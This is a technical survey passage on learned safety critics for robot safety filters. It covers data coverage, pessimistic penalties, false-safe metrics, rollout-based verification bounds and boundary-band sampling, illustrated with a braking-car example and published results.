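Here z is the world model's state and κ is a positive scaling factor. A transition with u above ε has a negative margin, as if the system had crashed. No target exceeds the margin, so the cap can now correct the sign, which it could not do earlier. In the two-action example, a large enough κ pushes the unvisited state's value below −0.2. The maximum is then the visited state's −0.2, and the target is −0.192 again. The recursion also carries the penalty back to earlier states, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before it reaches a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar.

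The score has to depend on the action as well as the state. In a test whose data contained no failures, Seo and colleagues tried a version that scored only how closely the predicted state resembled the data. It identified 56 per cent of the unsafe states, presumably because the world model had turned unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking ones. UNISafe identified 95 per cent. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced that to 43 per cent, while lowering it by the same amount mainly made UNISafe label some safe states unsafe. Careful calibration of ε is therefore very important, and setting it too high is more dangerous than setting it too low.

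On the car with the circular obstacle, UNISafe reduced the share of unsafe states rated safe from 30 to 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starting states that were truly safe, the learned fallback policy avoided the obstacle in 82 per cent of cases, up from 63. The remaining 18 per cent show that a much better boundary does not ensure a good fallback policy. Seo and colleagues also varied the number of random trajectories alongside the 1,000 expert ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the critic classifies correctly:

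| Random trajectories | Unsafe states in the data | Balanced accuracy without the penalty | Balanced accuracy with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A critic that gives the same answer everywhere scores 0.50. The dip at 100 trajectories suggests that results vary considerably between runs, but the penalty clearly helps most when unsafe data are scarce and stops helping once they make up about 9 per cent of the data. On this task, good coverage worked as well as pessimism.

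Coverage is harder to obtain on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three, and the drawbacks of pessimism are visible there. The arm failed in 41 per cent of attempts without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary learned filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter, and left 8 per cent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 per cent. With another task policy, trained by imitation, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent. UNISafe reduced it to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of attempts unfinished.

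The largest difference came from tests with a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe, even though the ordinary filter had a higher switching threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, to compensate for its inflated values. The replays contain only dangerous behaviour, so they don't measure how often a filter would obstruct a careful player.

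Disagreement between networks is an imperfect measure of their ignorance, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that even a familiar transition may be predicted badly. They also add a rule that halts the robot when even the fallback action is unfamiliar. This rule depends on the robot being able to stop immediately, which an arm beside a Jenga tower can do but a car at speed can't.

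### Learning only from recorded actions

V-OCBF avoids the problem at its source by removing the maximum over all actions. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a control barrier function from a fixed data set, and compute each target from the recorded next state x′ alone:

target = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}

B is the learned function. In the two-action example, the +0.4 enters the calculation only if the data contain the action that leads there.

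An ordinary squared-error fit to these targets would average over good and bad recorded actions, so it would describe the policy that collected the data. Tayal and colleagues therefore use expectile regression, which weights the squared error by τ when the target is above the network's output and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary fit. At τ = 0.9 the loss is nine times as large for an output that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so the fit moves towards the best recorded outcomes.

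Expectile regression approximates the maximum over recorded actions, but it can't do so when the right action is rare. For the braking car at 4 m and 4 m/s, full braking has a value of 0 and coasting has a value of −0.20. If the data contain both actions equally often, and we ignore discounting, the fitted value is −0.10 at τ = 0.5, −0.02 at τ = 0.9 and −0.002 at τ = 0.99. If only one recorded action in a hundred is full braking, the fitted value at τ = 0.9 is −0.18.

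In their main test, again a car steering around a round obstacle, V-OCBF was safe in 98.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 92.5 to 93.6 per cent for three other barrier methods trained offline. V-OCBF also had the largest safe set, at 92.6 per cent of the state space against 81.9 to 90.9 per cent for the others, so its safety did not come from shrinking the region where the car may drive.

The expectile accounts for only a small part of that lead. With τ = 0.5, the method already kept 96.5 per cent of episodes safe. The 98.3 per cent figure matches the result for τ = 0.99 in the paper's sensitivity test, but the paper's stated setting for the main experiments is τ = 0.9, which gave 97.7 per cent. The data were also unusually favourable because they left hardly any region of the state space empty. They came from 1,500 starting states drawn uniformly over that space, each followed by 500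 random steering actions, for a total of 750,000 transitions in a system with three state variables.

A comparison within the same experiment is more informative about unseen actions. When Tayal and colleagues trained the function through a learned model of the dynamics, which can evaluate actions missing from the data, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to the model's predictions for such actions. Using the learned model only when the filter runs lowered the share much less, since replacing it with the true dynamics raised the share only from 98.3 to 99.5 per cent.

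Setting τ too high brings back some of the optimism. If chance affects the next state, the best recorded outcome may be due more to luck than to the action. On a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the reward from 97 to 770 with no recorded violation cost. At τ = 0.99, the reward fell to 527 and the cost rose to 0.27.

Expectile regression also doesn't help with unseen states. The network still extrapolates where there is no data, and the filter uses the network's value and slope there as it would anywhere else. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tries to limit such errors by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The system then relies on extrapolated values less often, but a disturbance can still push it outside the data.

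### Penalising unseen actions

Earlier conservative critics left the maximum or the policy's choice in place and lowered the estimated safety of actions that the data lack. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic that estimates the probability of failure, so a higher output means more danger. Besides fitting the usual targets, training raises the output for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. If the network could set every output freely, the result would be

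Q(s,a) = y + c × (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

Here y is the ordinary target, c is the weight of the penalty, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and β(a|s) is that action's share of the buffer's data for the state. With c = 0.05, the penalty adds 0.45 to an action's failure probability if π(a|s) is ten times β(a|s), and subtracts 0.025 if π(a|s) is half of β(a|s). The adjustment depends on how common the action is in the buffer relative to the policy, not on how dangerous it is.

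During exploration, the system draws actions from the policy until one has an estimated failure probability below a threshold. After 100 failed attempts, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this reduced failure rates during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Even with the allowed failure rate set to zero, many failures occurred early in training, and the rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures to the untrained critic's large errors. We would expect the later drop if failures correct the critic's overestimates of safety, but the policy was also improving, which may have contributed. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

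A more specific drawback for a reachability critic is that the penalty shifts values by different amounts in different states, so zero no longer marks the boundary of the safe set. Seo and colleagues had this problem when they adapted two conservative methods, CQL and COMBO, to the block-pulling task, and they had to choose a new switching threshold from held-out data. CQL overrode only 2 per cent of actions, and the arm failed in 33 per cent of attempts. COMBO overrode 55 per cent, yet the arm failed in 41 per cent, the same rate as with no filter. Results from one task can't rule out that better-tuned versions would do better, but the COMBO result shows that frequent intervention doesn't mean the boundary is accurate.

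### Safe states that pessimism excludes

A pessimistic critic cannot distinguish dangerous unvisited states from safe ones. Seo and colleagues met this problem in the steering task, where a car that avoids the obstacle may leave the square that the data cover. Leaving the square is safe, but UNISafe would have counted it as a failure because the states outside are unfamiliar. They removed the penalty outside the square by tracking the car's true position. This is easy in a simulation, but on a real robot nobody may know which unfamiliar regions are harmless.

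The exclusions can also spread. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compute the safe set by starting with all states outside the failure set and shrinking it in rounds. Each round keeps only the states from which the recorded actions reach the previous round's set often enough. A safe state removed by mistake never returns, and every state that depended on it as a way out may then be removed too, whereas an unsafe state kept by mistake can still be removed in a later round. In value function updates, a value that is wrongly lowered can rise again if new data support it, but with a fixed data set and a permanent penalty, such data never arrive.

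To limit the damage, Wang and Zhang prevent the classifier from removing a recorded state in the first k rounds if at least k safe recorded steps follow it. In a deterministic system, those steps prove that the state is safe for that long. Wang and Zhang also prove that, if classification errors are small enough, the method keeps every state in a region where the recorded behaviour has at least some minimum probability of staying inside. Neither protection covers a safe state from which the data contain no safe action. For the braking car near its boundary, these are the states where nobody recorded nearly full braking.

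## How can gaps in coverage be detected?

More data and more pessimism both help most where coverage has gaps, so a designer needs to find the gaps. In a small system, the designer can do this by comparing the critic with a correct solution. For a larger system, the designer has only the equation, the training data and simulated trials, and a check based on any of these can miss a gap.

### Comparing the critic with a grid solution

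A grid solver supplies a reference value at every grid point, and it should use the same discount factor as the critic. At 4 m/s, for example, a discount of γ = 0.99 moves the braking car's boundary from 4.00 to 3.50 m. If a critic trained with that discount puts the boundary at 3.30 m, better coverage can correct at most the remaining 20 cm.

The simplest measures count the false safe and false unsafe states. A false safe rate can mislead, though, because authors divide the count by different totals. Take the critic from earlier that is exact everywhere except in the boundary band (|V| < 0.1), where its output is 0.2 too high. For states drawn evenly from the box, with d up to 10 m and v up to 5 m/s, the rates are:

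| False safe states as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| all states | 0.9% |
| states the critic calls safe | 1.1% |
| unsafe states | 4.4% |
| unsafe states in the boundary band | 100% |

The first three rates look acceptable, but a filter using this critic brakes too late whenever the task controller drives up to the boundary. Grouping the states by true value, for instance in steps of 0.1, makes the error obvious.

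Intersection over union (IoU) compares the critic's safe set Ŝ with the true safe set S:

IoU = |Ŝ ∩ S| / |Ŝ ∪ S|

Intersection over union (IoU) equals 1 when the predicted and true safe sets match and 0 when they don't overlap. The critic above scores 0.989. A critic that is 0.2 too low in the band scores 0.987, although its only fault is that it brakes early. IoU therefore has to be reported with a false safe rate, as it is in *VertexCBF* (2026). A false safe rate also has to be reported with IoU, because an empty safe set contains no false safe states. One of the methods compared in that paper predicted an empty safe set for a cart balancing a pole.

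*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) compares critics for a steered car that take the obstacle layout as an input. It reports recovery, the share of the true safe set that a critic labels safe. One critic's recovery was at least 98 per cent in each of nine types of layout, but it also labelled some unsafe states safe in every scene. In the worst type, 15 per cent of the simulated drives that started from states it labelled safe ended in a collision.

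Even two good measures together can fail to show where the errors are. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), changing the training loss raised the IoU for a steered car from about 0.92 to 0.94 and lowered the share of all states wrongly classed as safe from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. Neither figure shows how far the remaining errors lie from the boundary.

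Few systems are small enough to compare against a grid reference. *VertexCBF* has one for only seven of its 15 systems, those with at most four state variables. With more variables, the reference itself becomes doubtful. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses a coarse grid for a six-dimensional quadcopter and suggests that the grid spacing may cause the remaining failures. Jang and Xiao count a state as false safe only if the error exceeds the grid's tolerance. This is sensible, but it means that a coarse grid can't show whether the critic is correct within a thin band around the zero level set. Some papers use an approximate reference instead. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), this comparison exposed an overly optimistic safe set.

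### What a low training loss leaves out

A low loss on the replay buffer does not show that a critic is accurate at states missing from the buffer. Suppose every recorded car moves at 2 m/s or less. Since the car can only brake or coast, no transition leads to a higher speed. One critic is the true value, d − v²/4. Another is identical up to 2 m/s and equals d − 1 at all higher speeds. The two critics have the same Bellman loss on the buffer and on held-out data from the same source, but at 4 m/s they differ by 3 m. For a car 2 m from the wall at that speed, the first gives a value of −2 and the second gives +1.

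If the dynamics are known, the designer can compute the residual of the continuous-time equation at states outside the buffer. The second candidate doesn't change with speed above 2 m/s, so braking has no effect on it and its residual is −v. At 4 m/s the residual is −4, which makes the gap easy to see.

A small residual is still weak evidence of safety. Jang and Xiao prove that, in problems without disturbances, a candidate that has the correct values at the final time and satisfies the equation at almost every state can lie above the true value but never below it. The equation can fail at a kink in the function, which randomly drawn states have zero probability of hitting. A residual of zero at every sampled state therefore rules out underestimates of the value, which are harmless, but not overestimates, which are dangerous.

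The residuals also give an upper limit on the size of that error. If a candidate never exceeds the margin but overestimates the value by b at some state, the negative residuals along the path its own policy takes from there add up to at least b in absolute value. For the wrong candidate from the first section, d − v²/5, the residual under full braking is −0.2v. At 4 m and 4 m/s, the candidate gives 0.8, while the true value is 0. The car covers 4 m before it stops, so the residuals add up to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in absolute value, which in this case equals the overestimate.

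### Looking for gaps in the data

Without a reference or a model, the designer can still examine the data, starting by counting the recorded transitions by predicted value and action. For the braking car, the most important count is of transitions with a predicted value near zero and nearly full braking.

The counts will probably be very uneven. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that if the policy collecting the data stabilises the system, the recorded states cluster around the points where the system comes to rest. They compensate by sampling the first state of each episode more often than later ones during training.

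Sorting states by predicted value is unreliable because the predictions come from the critic under test. In the earlier example of cars 3 m from the wall, the straight line fitted to data up to 2 m/s crosses zero at 6.3 m/s, but the true boundary is at 3.5 m/s. If a later batch of data contains many cars at 6.3 m/s, the table will show excellent coverage of the boundary, although the true value of those states is about −7. At 3.5 m/s the line predicts +1.4, so the missing boundary states appear to be well inside the safe region and to need no more data. Counting states by the number of steps before a recorded crash doesn't rely on the critic's predictions, but it leaves out near misses.

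Distance to the nearest recorded state doesn't depend on the critic, but using it to detect gaps requires a threshold, and no single threshold suits every state because data have to be much denser near the boundary than elsewhere. If we count one metre and one metre per second each as one unit of distance, the car's value at 5 m/s can change by up to 2.7 per unit. If a recorded state has a value of 0.1, we therefore can't be sure of the sign at a state only 0.04 away. If the recorded value is 3, a state one unit away is still safe.

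In systems with more state dimensions, distance to the nearest sampled state also stops distinguishing covered states from uncovered ones. If a million states are spread evenly over a unit cube, the nearest one to a typical point is about 0.0006 away in two dimensions, 0.08 in six and 0.35 in 13. In 13 dimensions, nearly every state is therefore far from the data. Density estimates have the same weaknesses because they also need a threshold and many samples.

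These problems matter in practice, since UNISafe missed far more unsafe states when its threshold was slightly too high or when its score ignored the action.

An ensemble of critics can help detect gaps without a definition of distance. The designer trains several critics from different starting weights or on different samples of the data, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of poor coverage. Large disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence of good coverage. Suppose one critic is trained on data from cars at 0 to 1.9 m/s and another on data from cars at 0.1 to 2 m/s, all 3 m from the wall. Straight-line fits to the two data sets predict values of 1.25 and 1.10 at 4 m/s. The predictions differ by only 0.15, but the true value is −1, so both are more than 2 too high. Critics that share training targets can agree even more closely, because an error in the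 targets affects all of them.

A designer can test any of these diagnostics before relying on it by removing the data from a well-covered region, retraining, and checking whether the diagnostic flags that region. This at least shows whether it can detect a gap of known size, although real gaps may lie where the critic extrapolates differently.

### Simulating from states the critic calls safe

A simulator that can start the system in any state allows a more direct test. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, check whether the critic's own policy achieves the safety the critic predicts. They draw random states where the critic's output exceeds a level δ, run the policy from each one, and record the lowest margin. If any run fails, they raise δ to the highest output among the failed states and draw a new sample. The procedure stops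 when every run in a sample succeeds. The final sample is always drawn after δ is set, because δ would pass on any sample it was chosen to fit.

Two measures come out of such a test. The learned volume is the share of the state space that the critic calls safe. The verified volume is the share above a level δ at which the test supports a stated limit on the failure rate. For the critic d − v²/5 with a policy that brakes fully, we can calculate what a very large test would find:

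| Level δ | Share of the box above δ | Failure rate above δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.66 | 77% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 71% | 0% |

The true safe set makes up 79 per cent of the box. The learned volume is 83 per cent, and the verified volume is 77 per cent if the designer accepts a failure rate of 1 per cent, or 71 per cent if the designer accepts no failures. To remove every failure, δ has to match the worst error in the box, which is 1.25 and occurs at 5 m/s. That level also excludes a safe state, a car parked 1 m from the wall.

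The number of rollouts follows from a short calculation. Suppose that more than a share ε of the states above δ would fail. The probability that N independent rollouts all succeed is then less than (1 − ε)^N. The designer picks a small β as the acceptable probability of being fooled in this way and requires

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, which requires 23.03 / 0.01005, or 2,292, rollouts without a failure. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra rollouts, since lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number only to 3,666. A stricter failure rate takes many more, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so the test works for systems with far too many state variables for a grid.

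Lin and Bansal tested their method on a steered car avoiding a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. When they stopped DeepReach's training after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 epochs, the method raised the level δ to 0.37, more than the obstacle's radius. With full training, δ was −0.0016, so the critic was very slightly too cautious. For three cars avoiding one another, a nine-dimensional problem, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set. Lin and Bansal suggest using δ to compare critics when no reference solution exists.

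Requiring a sample without failures makes the result depend on a few outliers. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures among N rollouts. The condition becomes

Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0 to k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. With k = 0, it reduces to the earlier formula. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, ten failures are acceptable in about 4,640 rollouts, and about 800 failures are acceptable in 100,000 rollouts.

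In the three-car problem, tolerating failures increased the assured volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space but lowered the assured safety rate from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. Whether this is a good trade depends on where the extra failures lie. Lin and Bansal also derive the same condition from conformal prediction and prove that the two approaches are equivalent, so a designer gains nothing by running both.

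### A separate test for the boundary band

A limit on the overall failure rate can allow a much higher rate near the boundary. If a band just inside the critic's boundary holds 2 per cent of its safe set, an overall limit of 1 per cent allows half the states in the band to fail.

Such a critic's chance of passing depends on the version of the test. The version that tolerates no failures requires 2,292 successes in a row. If half of the band fails, the probability of this is only 10⁻¹⁰, so the test will almost certainly reject the critic. It is less reliable for smaller errors. If 5 per cent of the band fails, the overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and the critic passes one time in ten. The version that tolerates 800 failures in 100,000 rollouts is much more lenient. If 35 per cent of the band fails, the critic produces about 700 failures and nearly always passes.

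For example, the critic d − v²/5 has an overall failure rate of 1 per cent at δ = 0.66. A filter that switches at this level lets a car at 5 m/s come within 5.66 m of the wall, but the car needs 6.25 m to stop. Every time the task controller drives at the wall at this speed, the car crashes at about 1.5 m/s. The failure rate is calculated over states drawn evenly from the safe set, whereas a filter takes over only at the edge of that set.

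The remedy is to draw a second sample from the band alone. Lin and Bansal's condition holds for any distribution over the states, so if all 2,292 states sampled from the band succeed, the band's failure rate is bounded at 1 per cent. If the band holds 2 per cent of the safe set, finding that many states takes about 115,000 draws from the whole set, but only the states in the band need to be simulated.

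The band should be thick enough to include every state from which the filter might take over. At 20 control steps a second, a car coasting at 5 m/s loses 0.25 in value per step, so a filter that checks the next state will take over while the critic's output is between δ and δ + 0.25. For the critic d − v²/5 and δ = 0.66, 21 per cent of the states in this band fail, and a separate test would reveal failures after a few rollouts.

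Errors can also cluster in one part of the boundary. In Lin and Bansal's deliberately undertrained example, the failures clustered around one heading of the car, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. They then trained a second network to predict a rollout's outcome from its starting state, sorted the states into ten groups by predicted outcome, and tested each group separately. The verified safe set grew by 35 per cent. Each test adds a chance of a false pass, so ten tests with β = 10⁻¹⁰ have a combined chance of up to 10⁻⁹, which is still negligible.

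### When the fallback policy causes the failure

A successful rollout proves that the starting state is safe, at least in the simulator and for the length of the run, but a failed one is inconclusive because a better policy might have succeeded. The lowest margin under any policy can't exceed the true value, but it can be far below it.

Jang and Xiao's results contain a likely example. They trained DeepReach separately for each obstacle layout until its safe set had no false safe states compared with a grid solution. Even so, 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of the rollouts from that set ended in a collision. The policy is the most likely cause, although states within the grid's tolerance could explain some of the collisions.

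Errors in the critic can also prevent verification of states from which the policy is safe. Lin and Bansal (2023) studied a rocket that has to reach a landing zone while avoiding no-go zones. At a required safety rate of 99.99 per cent, they could not verify any part of the learned safe set. They then kept the policy and retrained the critic on the recorded outcomes of its rollouts, weighting optimistic errors 1,000 times as heavily as cautious ones. The verified volume rose from zero to 0.19 of the state space, although the policy had not changed.

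Rates based on rollouts need careful reading for the same reason. Feng and colleagues tested a policy for two cars that have to pass each other at a bottleneck, using only starting states that are safe by construction. The policy failed in 286 of 100,000 rollouts, yet the false positive rate was 100 per cent. This rate is the share of failed rollouts whose starting states the critic had classified as safe. The critic had correctly classified every starting state as safe, so all 286 failures counted as false positives.

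When a simulation fails from a state the critic calls safe, the designer can try other controls from that state to find out whether the critic or the controller is at fault. For a ten-dimensional quadrotor, where no grid solution exists, Jang and Xiao simulated about a thousand control sequences from each state and counted the state as safe if any of them avoided every obstacle. A successful sequence shows that the critic was right, but a thousand failures don't show that it was wrong, because a safe sequence may not have been among those tried. The search is least reliable near the boundary of the safe set. For a car that needs 98 per cent of its braking power to stop in time, a thousand sequences of random decelerations would almost certainly all fail, although full braking would succeed. The trial sequences should therefore include extreme controls.

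A filter that relies on the failed policy is unsafe at that state whether the critic's value is wrong or the policy is weak. The cause determines whether the critic or the policy needs better training.

Comparing a critic only with its own policy also fails to show how much of the true safe set the policy misses. If the critic learns the exact value of the earlier fallback policy, which brakes at only 1 m/s², every rollout agrees with the critic and the IoU measured against rollouts is 1. The IoU against the true safe set is only 0.75, because the policy uses only half of the available braking power. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) therefore measures IoU against rollouts of the learned controller and separately reports the error in the value where a true solution is available.

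When the system faces a disturbance such as wind, the rollouts use the worst disturbance according to the learned critic. If the critic underestimates the danger of some gust, the rollouts may never include that gust and will then succeed from unsafe states.

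## Does it help to sample around the critic's own estimate of the boundary?

Sampling around the critic's estimate of the boundary probably helps once that estimate is roughly right, but there is little direct evidence. The true boundary is unknown during training, so a sampler can only target states where the critic's output is close to zero. Other methods choose training states by how badly the critic violates its equation, or by where its policy takes the system, and some of these have better experimental support.

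### The procedure

A band sampler repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Draw candidate states evenly from the state space and evaluate the critic V_θ at each one.
2. Put the states with |V_θ(x)| < ε into a boundary buffer of fixed size.
3. Build each training batch partly from this buffer and partly from uniformly drawn states.
4. Refill the buffer as the critic changes, because old entries drift out of the band.

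For the braking car, with ε = 0.1 and the same box as before, about 2 per cent of the candidates pass, so filling a buffer of 4,096 states takes about 205,000 evaluations. This takes little compute because each evaluation is one pass through the network and needs no simulation. If 40 per cent of every batch comes from the buffer, the band gets about 20 times as many training states as under uniform sampling.

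A twentyfold increase matters only in small systems. In the earlier count of boundary cells, a million uniform draws put 0.2 samples in each cell with six state variables, and band sampling would raise this to 4. But each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by ten, so one or two more cancel the gain. With 13 variables, the network still has to interpolate almost everywhere.

### A band around the wrong boundary

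The earlier critic, d − v²/5, overestimates the brakes. At 4 m/s its band runs from 3.1 to 3.3 m, but the true boundary is at 4 m. Above 2 m/s the critic's band and the true band don't overlap, so the sampler collects no true boundary states there.

Such a band can still help, however. At 3.2 m and 4 m/s the critic's output is zero, and one step of full braking takes the car to a state where the output is −0.04. No other action does better, so the training target is negative and the critic's boundary moves outwards, towards the true one. The band then moves with it. At 4 cm per update, the boundary would need 20 or more updates to cover the missing 80 cm, although a network that generalises well could get there sooner.

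This correction relies on the critic's values outside the band. A car that brakes fully from 3.2 m leaves the critic's band after three steps and stops 0.8 m past the face of the wall. The targets in the band therefore depend on states that a pure band sampler never draws, and the network's output at those states can drift while the network is fitted to the band.

The correction also can't start where the critic has no boundary. The straight line fitted earlier to slow cars 3 m from the wall, 3.17 − 0.5v, still gives 0.67 at 5 m/s, the highest speed in the box, so no state at that distance falls in the band, although the true boundary is at 3.5 m/s. Refilling the buffer wouldn't help, because every refill uses the same wrong values.

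Uniform samples address both problems, but slowly when the missed region is small. If 30 per cent of a 4,096-state batch is sampled uniformly, a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the state space gets a training state about every eight batches, and a region that fills one millionth gets one about every 800 batches.

### Band sampling as part of a larger method

Feng and colleagues use band sampling in a solver that they test on systems with up to 80 state variables. Each batch of 4,096 states is 30 per cent uniform samples, 15 per cent states near target boundaries, 15 per cent near obstacle boundaries and 40 per cent near the critic's current estimate of the reachability boundary. The band around this estimate has a half-width of 0.1, and a buffer stores 4,096 states from it. Each batch uses about 1,640 of the stored states, so each one is reused every two or three batches on average.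 The critic could therefore overfit to the buffer unless training refills it often. The samples near targets and obstacles don't depend on the critic, which gives some protection against a badly placed band.

The method also changes how the policy learns. For each control input, it simulates one step at the highest setting and one at the lowest, then compares the critic's output at the two resulting states. The policy learns to copy the better setting, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts the policy by following the gradient of the critic's output.

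The third change is a time curriculum. Training starts at the end of the time horizon, where the value equals the margin, and works backwards through time windows, with a separate network for each. Before freezing a window, the method corrects that window's critic against simulated rollouts, giving extra weight to states wrongly classified as safe.

The curriculum should make band sampling safer because it starts from a boundary the designer knows, the edge of the failure set. For the car at 4 m/s, the boundary moves from 0 to 4 m as the horizon grows from zero to two seconds. It moves 20 cm in the first 0.05 s step, twice the band's half-width, so the sampler would have to rebuild the band at every step.

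Feng and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to fly through a gate while staying within speed limits. They compared it with a reinforcement-learning method and with MPC-guided DeepReach, which adds value estimates from a sampling-based planner to DeepReach's training. The verified volume here allows a failure rate of at most 1 per cent:

| Method | Learned volume | Verified volume | States from which the policy stays safe |
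|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.67% | 0% | 0% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 2.06% | 0% | 0.63% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% | 4.82% |

The safe set is small because gravity causes a breach of the vertical speed limit from most random starting states, whatever the controller does. A learned volume of 68 per cent is therefore far too high. The verified volume of zero is weaker evidence about that critic, because the test runs the method's own policy, which failed in every rollout. The new method's critic was slightly cautious, labelling as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which its policy survived.

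None of this shows how much the band sampling contributed, because Feng and colleagues' ablations remove or change several other components but never the boundary buffer. On the task with two cars at a bottleneck, the full method succeeds in 99.7 per cent of rollouts. Success falls to 9.3 per cent with one network instead of separate windows, to 65.6 per cent without the correction against rollouts, and to 85.5 per cent without the extra weight on false safe states. Conventional policy training gives 81 to 92 per cent. If the single-network version kept the same sampling mix, as seems likely, band sampling was far from sufficient on its own. Replacing only the boundary states, which make up 40 per cent of the mix, with uniform ones would measure their contribution.

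The full method had little advantage on a smoother problem. Feng and colleagues tested it on a network-control benchmark that has an exact solution, using 40 and 80 state variables. The method's false positive rate was 2.3 per cent with 40 variables and 2.1 per cent with 80, compared with 2.6 and 2.1 per cent for MPC-guided DeepReach.

The method has also worked on simulated and real cars. In 50 simulated races on familiar and new tracks, a filter built on the critic prevented all collisions. Without the filter, the controller crashed in 56 per cent of trials on familiar tracks and 48 per cent on new ones. A small physical car completed ten laps without a collision with the filter, but collided three times in the first lap without it. The critic receives more than 16,000 inputs, mostly the pixels of a map around the car, but the underlying state has only eight variables, including one for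 the strength of disturbances. The sampler can draw those eight and generate the image from the track map. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling over the entire state space scales poorly to high-dimensional tasks with physical contact, and suggest collecting data from episodes instead.

### Sampling where the equation fails

Residual-based sampling concentrates on states where the critic violates the continuous-time equation most. In the version that *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* tests, the probability of drawing a state is proportional to

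|r(x,t)| / (average |r|) + 1

Here r is the residual, and the 1 keeps half of the draws uniform. A state with ten times the average residual is 11 times as likely to enter the batch as a state with zero residual.

The residual can be large far from the boundary. For the critic d − v²/5, the residual is −0.2v at every distance. The sampler would draw cars at 5 m/s three times as often as parked ones, but the boundary band would get about 2 per cent of the samples, as under uniform sampling. Training on these samples would still correct the critic, because its error comes from a wrong estimate of braking at high speed, but many of them would be states where the sign of the value is not in doubt.

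The paper compares this approach with uniform sampling, with its own method, Steer2Reach, and with MPC-guided DeepReach. The first three use the same number of training points, and each figure averages three training runs. The table gives the IoU between the states the critic calls safe and those from which its own policy stays safe:

| System | State variables | Uniform | By residual | Steer2Reach | MPC-guided DeepReach |
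|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit game | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Control network | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Residual-based sampling did worse than uniform sampling on three of the five systems. Its small lead on the drone isn't meaningful, because the standard deviation between runs was above 0.2 for both methods. The racing car's equations contain terms divided by the speed and by its square, so small errors can produce large residuals at some speeds. The sampler may have concentrated its samples at those speeds, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

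### Sampling along steered trajectories

Steer2Reach draws starting states uniformly and simulates the system forward from each. At every step it applies the control and the disturbance that would be optimal if the current critic were correct, plus a little random noise. Training then reduces the residual at states picked at random from these trajectories, and the next update uses new trajectories simulated with the updated critic. In the main experiments, each update simulates 512 trajectories of 50 steps.

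For the braking car, this wouldn't raise the boundary band's share of the data. Full braking holds the true value constant, so trajectories neither enter nor leave the band. The noise barely changes this, because at the paper's setting it moves a state by about 0.014 in two seconds. Steering instead covers the whole route from a boundary state to the point where the car stops, and the boundary state's value depends on that route. A pure band sampler misses this route when its band is in the wrong place.

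Steering also works despite some critic errors that would make a band sampler sample in the wrong place. For example, the critic d − v²/5 misplaces the boundary, but its output still falls as speed rises, so it still selects full braking, which produces the correct trajectories. Steering fails when the critic's slope points in the wrong direction or is zero.

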